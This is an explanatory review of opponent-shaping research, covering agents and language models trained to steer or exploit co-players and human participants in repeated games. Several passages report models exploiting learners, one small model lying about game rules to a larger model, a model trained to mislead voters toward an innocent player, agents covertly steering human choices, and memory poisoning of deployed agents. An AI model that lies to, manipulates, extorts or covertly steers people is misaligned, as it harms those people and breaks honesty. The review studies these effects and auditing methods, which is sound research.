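- In a communication task, a speaker tells the agent which of three places to go to, using a code that the agent has to work out. The speaker keeps its code if the agent passes close by, and otherwise often changes it.

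SILI learned to stabilise its partner in every task and did about as well as an agent that could see the partner's true strategy. LILI and the other methods did worse. In the driving task, SILI was the only method that learned to avoid all collisions. When the nearby targets on the circle kept moving, the other methods chased them, while SILI went to the target further away that stayed still.

The communication task gives the strongest evidence for the bonus, because the agent has to make a detour to keep the speaker's code from changing. SILI learned the detour after about 250 meetings. LILI, which learned from the task reward alone, found it after about 1,250 but abandoned it because its reward dropped before the benefit of a stable partner appeared. Once the code stopped changing, SILI learned what it meant and eventually did better than the agent that could see the speaker's strategy.

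The size of the bonus mattered too. In a task with three targets, the agent failed to stabilise its partner when β was below 0.4 and got the best task reward when β was between 0.4 and 0.8. Above 0.8 it kept the partner still and neglected the task, and at β = 1 keeping the partner still was its only aim. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with a large bonus and reducing it, so that the agent first gets a steady partner and then learns to work with it.

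They also state that stabilising the partner should not reduce the agent's long-run reward when some strategy that the partner can settle into is as good for the agent as any other. They designed most of their tasks to meet this condition. The condition covers only the agent's reward, so a strategy that meets it may still be poor for the partner.

Wang and colleagues didn't report how the partners fared. The question hardly applies to most of them, since a script that moves a target around a circle gains or loses nothing. The slower driver presumably gains from a convention that prevents crashes, and a speaker trying to be understood gains from keeping one code. But LILI's air-hockey opponent had a reason to change its aim, because a striker that always shot at the same place would never score. The stability bonus would reward an agent for making the striker do that just as much as for getting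 two cars to agree on a lane.

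## Experiments: language models that shape and are shaped

Most of the agents described so far began training with random weights. A language model starts with what it learned from human writing, so it may already be cooperative, and it can argue, promise and lie. Some shaping methods are hard to apply to language models. LOLA's cross-derivatives are impractical with billions of weights, and Shaper relies on a recurrent network's memory, which most language models lack.

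### ShapeLLM

Garcia Segura and colleagues got around this by writing Shaper's memory as text. Their method, ShapeLLM, pairs two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The prompt lists the payoffs, and the model must answer with a single letter, such as C or D. Any other output counts as an illegal move and gets a lower reward than the worst outcome in the game.

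Training runs in trials. Each trial has five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games in parallel:

1. In each round, the learner sees the last pair of moves. The shaper also sees running counts of the outcomes since the trial began, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3".
2. After each episode, the learner updates its weights with PPO to raise its return per episode.
3. After the fifth episode, the shaper updates its own weights, also with PPO, to raise its total return over the trial.

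The table shows average scores per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 4. In Chicken, if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. Every pair of naive learners settled into having one driver go straight and the other swerve, so they averaged 2, whereas the shaper almost always got the 3.

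In Stag Hunt, a game of trust, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, two who both hunt hare get 1 each, and a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hare. When one player was a shaper, every pair hunted stag. The shaper pursued only its own reward, as in the other games, but in Stag Hunt the outcome with the highest reward for the shaper is also the best one for the learner.

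Garcia Segura and colleagues also made a prisoner's dilemma in which only the shaper got 6 for mutual cooperation. The learner still had its usual incentive to defect, but it learned to cooperate and scored 2.86. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs would not have worked as well, because cooperating would raise the shaper's reward by 2 whatever the learner did. The shaper would therefore have no reason to withhold cooperation from a defector, and in equilibrium the learner would defect.

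In matching pennies, the shaper won more than 99% of rounds. Its wins were split evenly between heads and tails, so the learner probably wasn't just repeating one move, and the shaper must have been exploiting a pattern in how the learner reacted to the previous round. The researchers had cut the learner's learning rate to a tenth of the normal value because, at the normal rate, even two naive learners fell into fixed patterns in this game.

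### How a learner ends up below mutual defection

Early in the shaper's training in the prisoner's dilemma, both models cooperated a lot. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it for a while at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing.

In this game, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so one can work out from the final scores how often each model cooperated. The learner cooperated in more than 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%.

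Like the learners that M-FOS and Shaper exploited, this one did worse than it would have by always defecting, which earns at least 1 a round here. A fully adapted player would earn at least that much, even against an extortioner. If it cooperates in every round, it earns at least 1 only if the extortioner cooperates in at least a third of them, which limits the extortioner to 3.67. The shaper's 3.96 is above that limit because its learner wasn't playing a best reply.

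The learner probably kept cooperating because it had almost stopped defecting. PPO makes defection more likely only if the model sometimes defects and gets a higher reward for it. A learner that cooperates in more than 99% of rounds defects less than once, on average, in the 100 rounds it learns from at each update. The shaper's three phases fit this explanation, since it made cooperation rewarding until the learner rarely defected, and only then stopped cooperating itself.

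One of the paper's robustness checks supports the same conclusion. When the researchers listed the two actions in reverse order in the prompt, both models initially cooperated about 99% of the time. In some runs they kept cooperating, although each would have gained by defecting. Garcia Segura and colleagues had to add a temporary bonus for varying the moves. With it, the shaper again reached 3.99 and the learner fell to 0.02.

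Shapers scored similarly, between 3.95 and 3.99, when trained against learners that started out more cooperative or less cooperative. Presenting the payoffs as a table weakened the effect, with the shaper scoring 3.50 and the learner 0.53.

These scores come from games each shaper played with the learner it had trained alongside, whereas Khan and colleagues had tested Shaper on new learners. The researchers also tuned the shaper's training settings separately for different games and learners. The results show that one small model can lead another into a very bad position, but they don't show that an already trained shaper could do this to a new learner.

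### Is it just the extra information?

The shaper sees more than the learner does, so Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the extra information alone could explain its success. They trained two naive learners and gave one of them counts of the outcomes so far in the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma both still scored 1.00, and in matching pennies both stayed close to 0.

In Chicken, the better-informed learner seemed to benefit, scoring 2.60 against the other learner's 1.38. But the two models' initial habits already favoured it. When the researchers changed the letters that stood for the other player's moves, those habits changed, and the better-informed learner scored 1.00 while the other scored 3.00. A shaper trained against a learner with the same new letters still scored 2.99.

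Extra information within an episode is therefore not enough. Unlike the better-informed learner, the shaper keeps its counts from one episode to the next and learns from its total reward over all five episodes. No experiment gave a model only one of these features, so it's unclear which one matters.

### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

ShapeLLM's naive learners chose single letters. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained larger models, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, on three games of ten rounds each:

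- A prisoner's dilemma with the conventional payoffs. The actions are called A and B, so that the models are less likely to recognise the game.
- Split No-Comm, in which two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both agents know all the values. Each agent proposes how much to keep, and if the proposals add up to more than there is, the items are divided in proportion to them.
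- Trust-and-Split, in which the agents divide ten coins. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Each agent sends one message before they propose a split, and both see the hands and proposals afterwards.

If both agents in Trust-and-Split ask for all the coins, each gets five. Five coins are worth 50 to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so over many rounds each agent averages 27.5. If the agent with the winning hand takes all ten coins each round, both average 50. To reach that average, the agents have to tell the truth about their hands and trust each other to give up the coins in later rounds.

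Piche and colleagues first used ordinary reinforcement learning, with each model playing against itself to maximise its own reward. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all learned to play greedily in all three games. In Trust-and-Split, they exchanged truthful messages about their hands but still demanded every coin.

In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started out more cooperative than this and became less so during training. Piche and colleagues attribute the early cooperation to what the models learned before playing the game. Newer models may show little cooperation to begin with. *CoopEval* (2026) found that all the modern models it tested, large and small, defected throughout in social dilemmas with no added mechanism to support cooperation.

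### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, which teaches an agent to reciprocate. The advantages that the method relies on are hard to estimate for language models. In single-turn tasks, a common solution is to sample several answers to one prompt and compare each answer's reward with the average of the others. In a ten-round conversation every turn has a different prompt, so this would mean sampling many continuations at every turn. Piche and colleagues instead played several complete games with the same random seed, which gave the agents the same hands or item values in every game. The advantage in round *t* of game *k* is then

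*A*(*t*, *k*) = *G*(*t*, *k*) − average of *G*(*t*, *m*) over the other games *m*

where *G* is the agent's discounted return from that round onwards. If an agent earns 60 from round 3 onwards in one game, and 40, 50 and 50 in the other three, its advantage in the first game is about 13. This removes the luck of the deal. It is still a rough estimate, because the games drift apart as they go on, and a high return from round 3 may be due to goodwill earned in round 2.

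They also had each agent play half its games against earlier versions of itself, so that it didn't adapt only to its latest habits.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators. They lost the first round against unconditional defectors and defected from then on. The table gives average rewards per round in the other two games, with the first-named agent's reward first. The cooperators in Split No-Comm follow a fixed rule, while those in Trust-and-Split are models trained on the sum of both agents' rewards.

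| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy agent | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

A greedy agent gains very little by facing an Advantage Alignment agent instead of another greedy one. However, the Advantage Alignment agent partly exploits cooperators. In Trust-and-Split, a cooperator gets 37.1 against it, twice what it gets against a greedy agent but well below the 49.9 it gets against another cooperator. The small networks that Duque and colleagues trained had cooperated with unconditional cooperators, so the larger models were somewhat more exploitative in these bargaining games.

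Training was unreliable. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in the greedy outcome. If those two scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50. All three attempts to train another model, Olmo 3 7B, with the same settings failed, and its output became garbled.

Ablations removed one part of the method at a time. Without the Advantage Alignment term, agents became greedy in every game. Games against earlier versions of the agents mattered most in Split No-Comm, where the score fell from 111 to 83 without them. The group baseline mattered most in Trust-and-Split, where the score fell from 41 to 27 without it. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce reliable cooperation in the other two games.

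### Training a learner against a frozen agent

Piche and colleagues froze an agent and trained a new learner, a 7-billion-parameter model, against it in the game Trust-and-Split. Meulemans and colleagues had earlier trained a new learner against a frozen LOLA agent.

They first froze GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit it. One tactic was to lie about the rules. When the smaller model held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and used its reasoning to calculate the split. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, had the same result after about 150 steps. Either model might well catch such a crude lie at higher effort, but neither was tested at that setting.

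In experiments with eight seeds, the new model learned to cooperate when the frozen agent had been trained with Advantage Alignment. It found no way to earn more, because the frozen agent punished greed and resumed cooperating when its partner did.

The two outcomes involve different kinds of influence. The smaller model only had to discover, over many games, which messages worked on GPT-OSS-120B. It didn't shape that model's learning, because GPT-OSS-120B learned nothing. In the test with Advantage Alignment, the frozen agent shaped the learner. Its weights never changed, but its responses determined which actions brought the learner reward, and so what the learner learned. Press and Dyson's extortioner also steers learners with a fixed strategy, though towards a much less equal split.

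### Foresight Policy Optimization

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Foresight Policy Optimization (FoPO), which starts from LOLA's objective and cuts its computation enough for use with language models.

FoPO uses one message from agent 1 and the reply from agent 2. The objective for this exchange contains the probability of the message multiplied by the probability of the reply. Each probability depends on only one agent's parameters, so LOLA's cross-derivative splits into a product of two ordinary gradients, which can be calculated without computing a second derivative. Wang and colleagues also drop one of the two terms in the full derivative. Foerster and colleagues had already dropped the same term, though Wang and colleagues present the omission as a departure from earlier work.

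Multiplying out the formula shows that the correction makes agent 1's ordinary update for a message larger if the reply went better than expected for agent 2, and smaller if it went worse. Agent 2 will repeat replies that worked for it, so agent 1 should give more weight to what happened in those exchanges.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B on two dialogue games. In the cooperative one, a speaker names one feature of an object at a time until a listener can identify it. In the competitive one, an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, and the defender tries to guess the word first. They then tested the models on seven unfamiliar games from the γ-Bench benchmark. Llama averaged 60.1 with FoPO and 56.7 with PPO, and Qwen averaged 64.3 with FoPO and 62.1 with PPO.

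These gains in strategic skill are modest, and they are weak evidence about shaping. One model played both sides from different prompts, so there was no separate learner to help or harm. The co-player update that FoPO anticipates is a change to the same weights it is training.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) introduces DUOS, which replaces the hand-derived formula with a learning rule it discovers by interacting with co-players. Once deployed, DUOS doesn't need access to their policies or parameters. The paper tests it on matrix games and the Coin Game, so we don't yet know whether it would work with language models.

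### Larger models and free conversation

The newer experiments with open-ended conversation train one model to influence others whose weights stay fixed. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a 30-billion-parameter buyer to haggle over real products. The buyer has a secret budget, the seller has a secret cost, and the buyer's reward is the share of the gap between them that it captures. A deal at the seller's cost earns 1, while a deal at the full budget or no deal at all earns 0.

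The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which led to deadlock. It then made more reasonable offers, and later returned to low ones once it got better at keeping the seller talking. In one example, with a budget of $56, it opened at $10, worked up to $30, said it could "go no higher", and got the deal.

The trained buyer averaged a reward of 0.77, compared with 0.01 before training and 0.40 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. What it learned also carried over to a seller it had not trained against. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer averaged 0.41, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 was also the buyer. But it closed only 75% of the possible deals with the new seller, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4, and each lost deal left both sides with nothing.

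Unlike the learner facing ShapeLLM, which couldn't leave the game, the training seller could refuse any offer, and it could never accept a price below its cost. The buyer could therefore exploit it only by getting an unfair split. On the deals they closed, the buyer took about 84% of the gap.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) came closer to an influence reward. They used games such as Avalon, in which some players secretly belong to an evil team. In one task, the other players voted on a proposal, read a message from the model being trained, and voted again. The model's reward depended on whether the final vote matched its target outcome, with an extra signal for how far the votes had moved. Comparing the two votes serves the same purpose as the counterfactual in Jaques and colleagues' influence reward,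 but this reward also specifies the direction of the change.

All five models, which had 4 to 14 billion parameters, got better at this during training. The rate at which votes went the intended way rose by 10.6% to 21.3%. Rewarding models only for winning whole games had given much less consistent results, probably because a win depends on many things besides one persuasive message.

In another task, the model played a Minion, who knows which player is the Werewolf and has to get the others to vote for an innocent player. DeepSeek-7B increased the votes for its chosen victim by 28.7%, compared with only 3.2% for Qwen2.5-14B.

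Jaques and colleagues had relied on listeners learning to ignore unhelpful messages. Zhang and colleagues kept the listeners' weights fixed, so the listeners couldn't learn from one game to be more careful in the next, however often the Minion misled them.

### Which kind of shaping applies to deployed agents?

ShapeLLM changed its co-player's weights, so the co-player's new behavior would have carried over into later games. The buyer and the Minion changed their co-players' behavior only for the length of one conversation. Weis and colleagues found with small models that adaptation within an episode can also make an agent vulnerable to extortion.

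A co-player can influence any deployed language model within a conversation, because the model responds to what it reads, but can shape it through weight updates only if the developer keeps training the model on its interactions. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that co-players could shape and exploit models that learn continually, with no access beyond the interaction.

Even then, shaping would be much harder than in the ShapeLLM experiments. The learner there played only the shaper, so the shaper influenced everything it learned from. A developer would more likely pool conversations with many users, and one user's share of each update would be small. The developer might also filter the data, or train the model on a reward that the shaper had no information about. A shaper that ran a large number of accounts could overcome some of these obstacles, but no experiment has tested this.

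Many agents also keep notes between conversations. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) models a deployed agent as a language model with fixed parameters, surrounded by software that gives it a persistent memory and a set of installed skills, both of which can change between interactions. A co-player that got a false claim into the memory, for instance that a certain seller never lowers its prices, could affect later conversations without changing the model's weights. None of the co-players in these experiments had such a memory, so the results don't show how easily another agent could shape one.

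## Experiments with people as the co-players

People can't play enough games to train a method such as Shaper, and nobody can reset them between attempts. Agents meant to influence people are therefore usually trained instead on a model of human choices or on recordings of people playing.

### Training against a model of human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, followed the same procedure in three tasks:

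1. They took choices that people had made in an ordinary version of the task and fitted a small recurrent network to predict each choice from the earlier choices and rewards.
2. They froze this network and trained an agent by reinforcement learning to steer it.
3. They let the trained agent run the task for new participants, whom they recruited online. In two of the tasks, the fitted network followed each person's choices, and its internal state gave the agent an estimate of what the person had learned so far.

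In the simplest task, a person repeatedly picks one of two squares and sees a smiling or a sad face. The agent tries to get the person to pick one particular square by deciding beforehand which squares will be rewarded on each trial. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to data from 484 people and tested the agent on 157 others, who picked the target square 70% of the time.

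The agent did this by hiding the other square's rewards. Once a person had settled on the target, the agent placed rewards on the other square, which used up the quota without the person noticing. Some people occasionally tried the other square and went straight back if it gave no reward, so the agent placed a reward there on the next trial, after they had switched back.

In the second task, people press a key when they see a common shape and hold back when they see a rare one. The agent controlled only the order of the 350 trials and didn't see how anyone responded. The 139 people who got the agent's order made 11.7 mistakes on average, a small increase over the average of 9.5 when the order was random.

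The square-picking task also shows that people don't learn quite like a simple algorithm. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another agent to steer a Q-learner, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. The Q-learner picked the target 73% of the time under this agent, but the network fitted to people picked it only 58% of the time. The agent trained to steer people reached only 55% with the Q-learner. Success in steering one kind of learner is therefore poor evidence of success with another.

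Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, ran a competition to test whether shaping people's choices requires a fitted model. Academic teams used either quantitative models or qualitative principles from psychology, and a quantitative model won.

### A selfish trustee and a fair one

In the first two tasks the agent controls the rewards or the stimuli, which no ordinary player can do. The third task is closer to opponent shaping because the agent is one of two players. In each of ten rounds, a human investor receives 20 units and can pass any number of them to the agent, who acts as trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee then returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled amount.

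Dezfouli and colleagues first had 232 people play against a trustee that repaid at random. People tended to invest more after a larger repayment. The researchers fitted a network to how these people played, then trained two trustees against it with the same method but different rewards. The selfish trustee earned whatever it kept. The fair trustee got no reward until the end, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two players' totals.

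| | Selfish trustee | Fair trustee |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 209 | 155 |
| Repayments | High at first, then much lower, and nothing in the last round | Higher overall, and later in proportion to the investment |
| Result | Earned more than the fair or the random trustee | Smaller gap between the players than with the selfish or the random trustee |

Both trustees began by building trust. The selfish one returned up to 75% of very small early investments to encourage larger ones. The fair one also needed larger investments, because an investor who invests fewer than 5 units keeps more than the trustee can receive. The investor could therefore learn little from a generous first repayment about which trustee they were playing with.

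"Fair" here means only that the two players end up with equal amounts. If the investor sends 5 units and gets nothing back, each player has 15. If the investor sends all 20 and gets half of the tripled amount back, each has 30. The fair trustee's reward is the same in both cases, so a designer who wants people to do well has to reward the total too.

### Do people give in to extortion?

In Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, 60 students each played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one of four fixed programs. Two of the programs were extortionate, rewarding cooperation but keeping most of the gains. The other two were generous, also rewarding cooperation but never ending up ahead of a co-player. The students didn't know they were playing a computer.

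The strong extortioner used the same three-to-one ratio as Press and Dyson's example. A student who cooperated fully could have earned 1.91 points a round (one point was worth 10 cents), and the program would have earned 3.73. The students averaged about 1.28 and the program 1.92. The extortionate programs cooperated less than the people they played and earned more, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

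The students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 68% against the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one person in 30 facing a generous program. When a student facing the strong extortioner cooperated 10 percentage points less often, the program lost 2.9 cents a round and the student lost 1.1 cents.

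A naive learner should come to cooperate with both kinds of program, since the reward for cooperating is about the same. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck et al., 2022) tested this with the same data. With the two strong programs, students cooperated in 31% of their moves in the first three rounds. In the last three, they cooperated in 85% of their moves against the generous program but only 33% against the extortioner.

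McAvoy and colleagues then simulated a naive learner and a learner with two goals. The second learner sometimes tried to raise the players' total payoff and sometimes tried to reduce the difference between their payoffs, giving priority to the difference when it was large. The students had failed to cooperate fully with extortioners, and only the second learner did the same.

Reciprocity alone, without any concern for fairness, might explain much of this. The students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. A student who kept to those two rates throughout would cooperate in roughly 37% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 63% against the generous ones, which accounts for most of the observed gap. Fixed rates don't explain why cooperation with the generous programs kept rising, from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76%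 in the last ten.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the earlier students had needed more time, or had objected to unfair treatment because they thought it came from a person. They ran the two strong programs against 256 students, for either 60 or 500 rounds, and told half of the students that they were playing a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity only when students played 500 rounds and knew their co-player was a computer.

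| Study | Program | Rounds | Did people know it was a computer? | Program's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbe and colleagues | Strong extortion | 60 | No | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| Hilbe and colleagues | Strong generosity | 60 | No | 2.37 | 2.80 |
| Wang and colleagues | Strong extortion | 500 | Yes | 2.94 | 1.65 |
| Wang and colleagues | Strong generosity | 500 | Yes | 2.26 | 2.75 |

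The people's scores in the table follow from their average earnings in the first study and from the programs' fixed payoff ratios in the second.

In the long games where people knew they were playing a computer, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortioner's average payoff was 3.13, slightly above the payoff for mutual cooperation. In the long games where people didn't know, cooperation with the extortioner fell over time, so playing longer was not enough by itself to increase cooperation.

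People behaved somewhat like naive learners, but only when they had plenty of time and knew that they faced a machine. A naive learner has no beliefs about what its co-player is, so the learning models in the earlier experiments omit a factor that made a large difference here. Knowing that they faced a machine also made people easier to extort in this game, although people usually benefit from such knowledge.

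### When winning pays extra

The programs in these experiments couldn't respond to punishment, but a human extortioner can, and might back down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had 51 pairs of students play each other for 49 rounds. In some pairs, one player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the partner. In others, either player could win it, and the rest had no such bonus.

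The bonus was large compared with the €14.70 each player would have earned by cooperating throughout. Cooperation fell from 55% without the bonus to 35% with it, and average earnings from the game fell from 23 to 19 cents a round. When only one player could win the bonus, 10 of the 18 eligible players won it.

Becks and Milinski identified the bonus winners whose play looked like extortion. Their partners often defected in response, but the winners did not become more cooperative. When only one player was eligible for the bonus, nearly all of these winners cooperated less as the game went on. They earned less from the game than generous players in the pairs without a bonus, and came out ahead only because of the extra €10. Their strategies only roughly fitted Press and Dyson's definition of extortion.

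An agent that receives an influence reward is also rewarded from outside the game. A co-player can punish the agent by lowering its payoff from the game, but if the influence reward is large enough, the punishment won't change what the agent does.

Power can have a similar effect. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player in each group could replace a co-player. Those who used this power to extort averaged 27.1 cents a round and their co-players 16.1, compared with 22.1 for both when the powerful player didn't extort. Without such an advantage, extortion tends to fail. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people do try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts ended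 cooperation.

### Learning influence from recorded games

Influence can also help people do a job better. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players fill pots with onions or tomatoes, plate the soup and deliver it. The agents learned from recordings of two people playing together, without a simulator or any practice with people.

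The recordings contained few useful examples. People played normally in 20 games, and in five others one player had a secret extra task of moving ingredients to the counters. Hong and colleagues then changed the goal. Soup counted double in one kitchen if the human partner delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes.

In the first kitchen, the agent learned to leave a plate on the counter near its partner and fetch ingredients. In one game, the partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had done this on purpose, but some players had put down a plate they didn't need, and others had picked up a plate because it was nearby. Offline reinforcement learning can combine these behaviors because it learns the value of each situation from whatever followed it in any of the games.

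Ten people tested the agents, playing 30 games with each method in each kitchen. Teams with the offline agent scored higher than teams with agents that imitated the recorded players or with an agent trained in simulation.

A second agent also estimated its partner's current strategy from recent moves. When tomato soup counted double, the agent blocked a partner heading for the onions and returned to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes. It scored higher with people than several alternatives, including a version of LILI (the method that trapped a moving target) adapted to recorded data.

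To check that the improvement came from influencing people, Hong and colleagues replaced the person with a script that always fetched onions. All the methods then scored about the same, which is good evidence that the agent's advantage depended on a partner it could influence. Hong and colleagues also point out that teams scored much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence, because the pots start empty and any team would need time to deliver its first soup.

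People did better with the agent, judging by the team's score. It isn't clear that they learned anything, because nobody tested them afterwards with a different partner. The researchers also chose what counted as better. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong objective could use the same skill to make people perform worse.

### How people play Cleanup

The influence reward had some of its best results in Cleanup, the five-player game with the orchard and the river. Many researchers have used this game to model human cooperation, but Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say nobody had checked it against real people. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, they had 120 people play it in groups of five.

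In one condition, each player had a distinct colour and everyone could see how much each player had recently cleaned. In the other, a player's four companions looked alike and players saw only their own cleaning record. People cleaned much more when others could identify them, and their groups collected more apples. Groups also took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, and those that took turns more consistently tended to earn more.

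Hughes and colleagues built learning agents that reproduced these results. Besides the reward for apples, each agent received a penalty for cleaning less than the group's average and a much smaller penalty for cleaning more. The effect of anonymity is partly built in, because the penalties depend on information that the researchers scrambled in the anonymous condition. The turn-taking is more impressive, because no part of the reward was for taking turns.

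Turn-taking also makes each person's behavior predictable from what the others do. When a cleaner leaves the river for the orchard, the others can expect apples to run low soon unless somebody takes over, so each departure is a cue for the next player to start cleaning.

Hughes and colleagues believe that the influence reward wouldn't predict the effect of anonymity on people, because it doesn't explicitly require agents to keep track of who is who. They didn't test this by training influence-rewarded agents under anonymity. Anonymity might affect one version of the reward, which relies on predicting each co-player's next move, because this might be harder if the co-players all looked the same. Even though the reward makes agents cooperate in Cleanup, people may cooperate there for different reasons, and the human results suggest that reputation is a large part of why they do.

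### Language models as partners

People now play repeated games with much more capable partners. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2 and the rest with another person. Each participant played seven games. Every round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted five rounds on average.

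Without chat, people cooperated with the model in 49% of rounds. A single conversation before each game raised this to 84%, and talking before every round added less than one percentage point. When people could talk every round, they cooperated with the model about 8 percentage points more than with another person, though this difference had faded by the last three games.

People also used different strategies with the model than with a human partner. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy with a human partner, at 40%, but Anwar and Georgalos estimated that nobody used it with the model. They estimated that 40% cooperated unconditionally with the model, compared with 15% with a human partner. These estimates are uncertain because there were so few defections that it is hard to tell who would have retaliated. People carried out only about half of their threats to punish a defection.

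This was a study of cooperation, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to shape anyone. It usually started by cooperating and rarely defected first. A partner trained to exploit people could start the same way, as the selfish trustee did, and it could easily exploit people who cooperate unconditionally. The experiment doesn't show how quickly they would notice the exploitation.

By contrast, in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, Petrova (2026) reports on experiments in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that an AI was making their partner's decisions. Conversation may explain why these results differ from Anwar and Georgalos's. Anwar and Georgalos had no pairs of people who played without chat, so they couldn't test whether, without chat, people would have cooperated less with the model than with a person.

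*Learning to Lie* (2025) comes closer to studying harmful influence. Participants worked in a team with a malicious AI agent and decided how much influence each teammate should have based on how much they trusted that teammate. Attacks trained with reinforcement learning damaged the teams' performance.

### From the laboratory to deployed systems

None of these experiments observed a deployed product. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues note that billions of people use systems that control when they receive rewards, and that no practical method existed for detecting whether those systems were covertly steering them. They propose an auditing method that fits tiny networks to people's choices. They report that in a two-option task, adversarial agents mainly changed how the fitted networks responded to unrewarded choices. An auditor might therefore find signs of steering in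 how people respond when they receive no reward, even if their behaviour otherwise looked normal.

The laboratory results could overstate what an agent can do to people in ordinary life. Dezfouli and colleagues paid each participant 40 cents, plus one cent per smiling face or unit earned in tasks that awarded them, so participants had little reason to look for a hidden pattern. Someone negotiating a salary would probably be more careful, and could also ask a friend for advice or refuse to deal with the agent again, neither of which was possible for participants in most of these experiments.

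They could also understate it. The selfish trustee had ten rounds with each person and a model fitted to 232 strangers, whereas a deployed system might have years of one person's choices to learn from. The experiments also measured behaviour only while the agent was present, so they can't show whether a person who has spent months with such an agent would keep choosing the same way without it.
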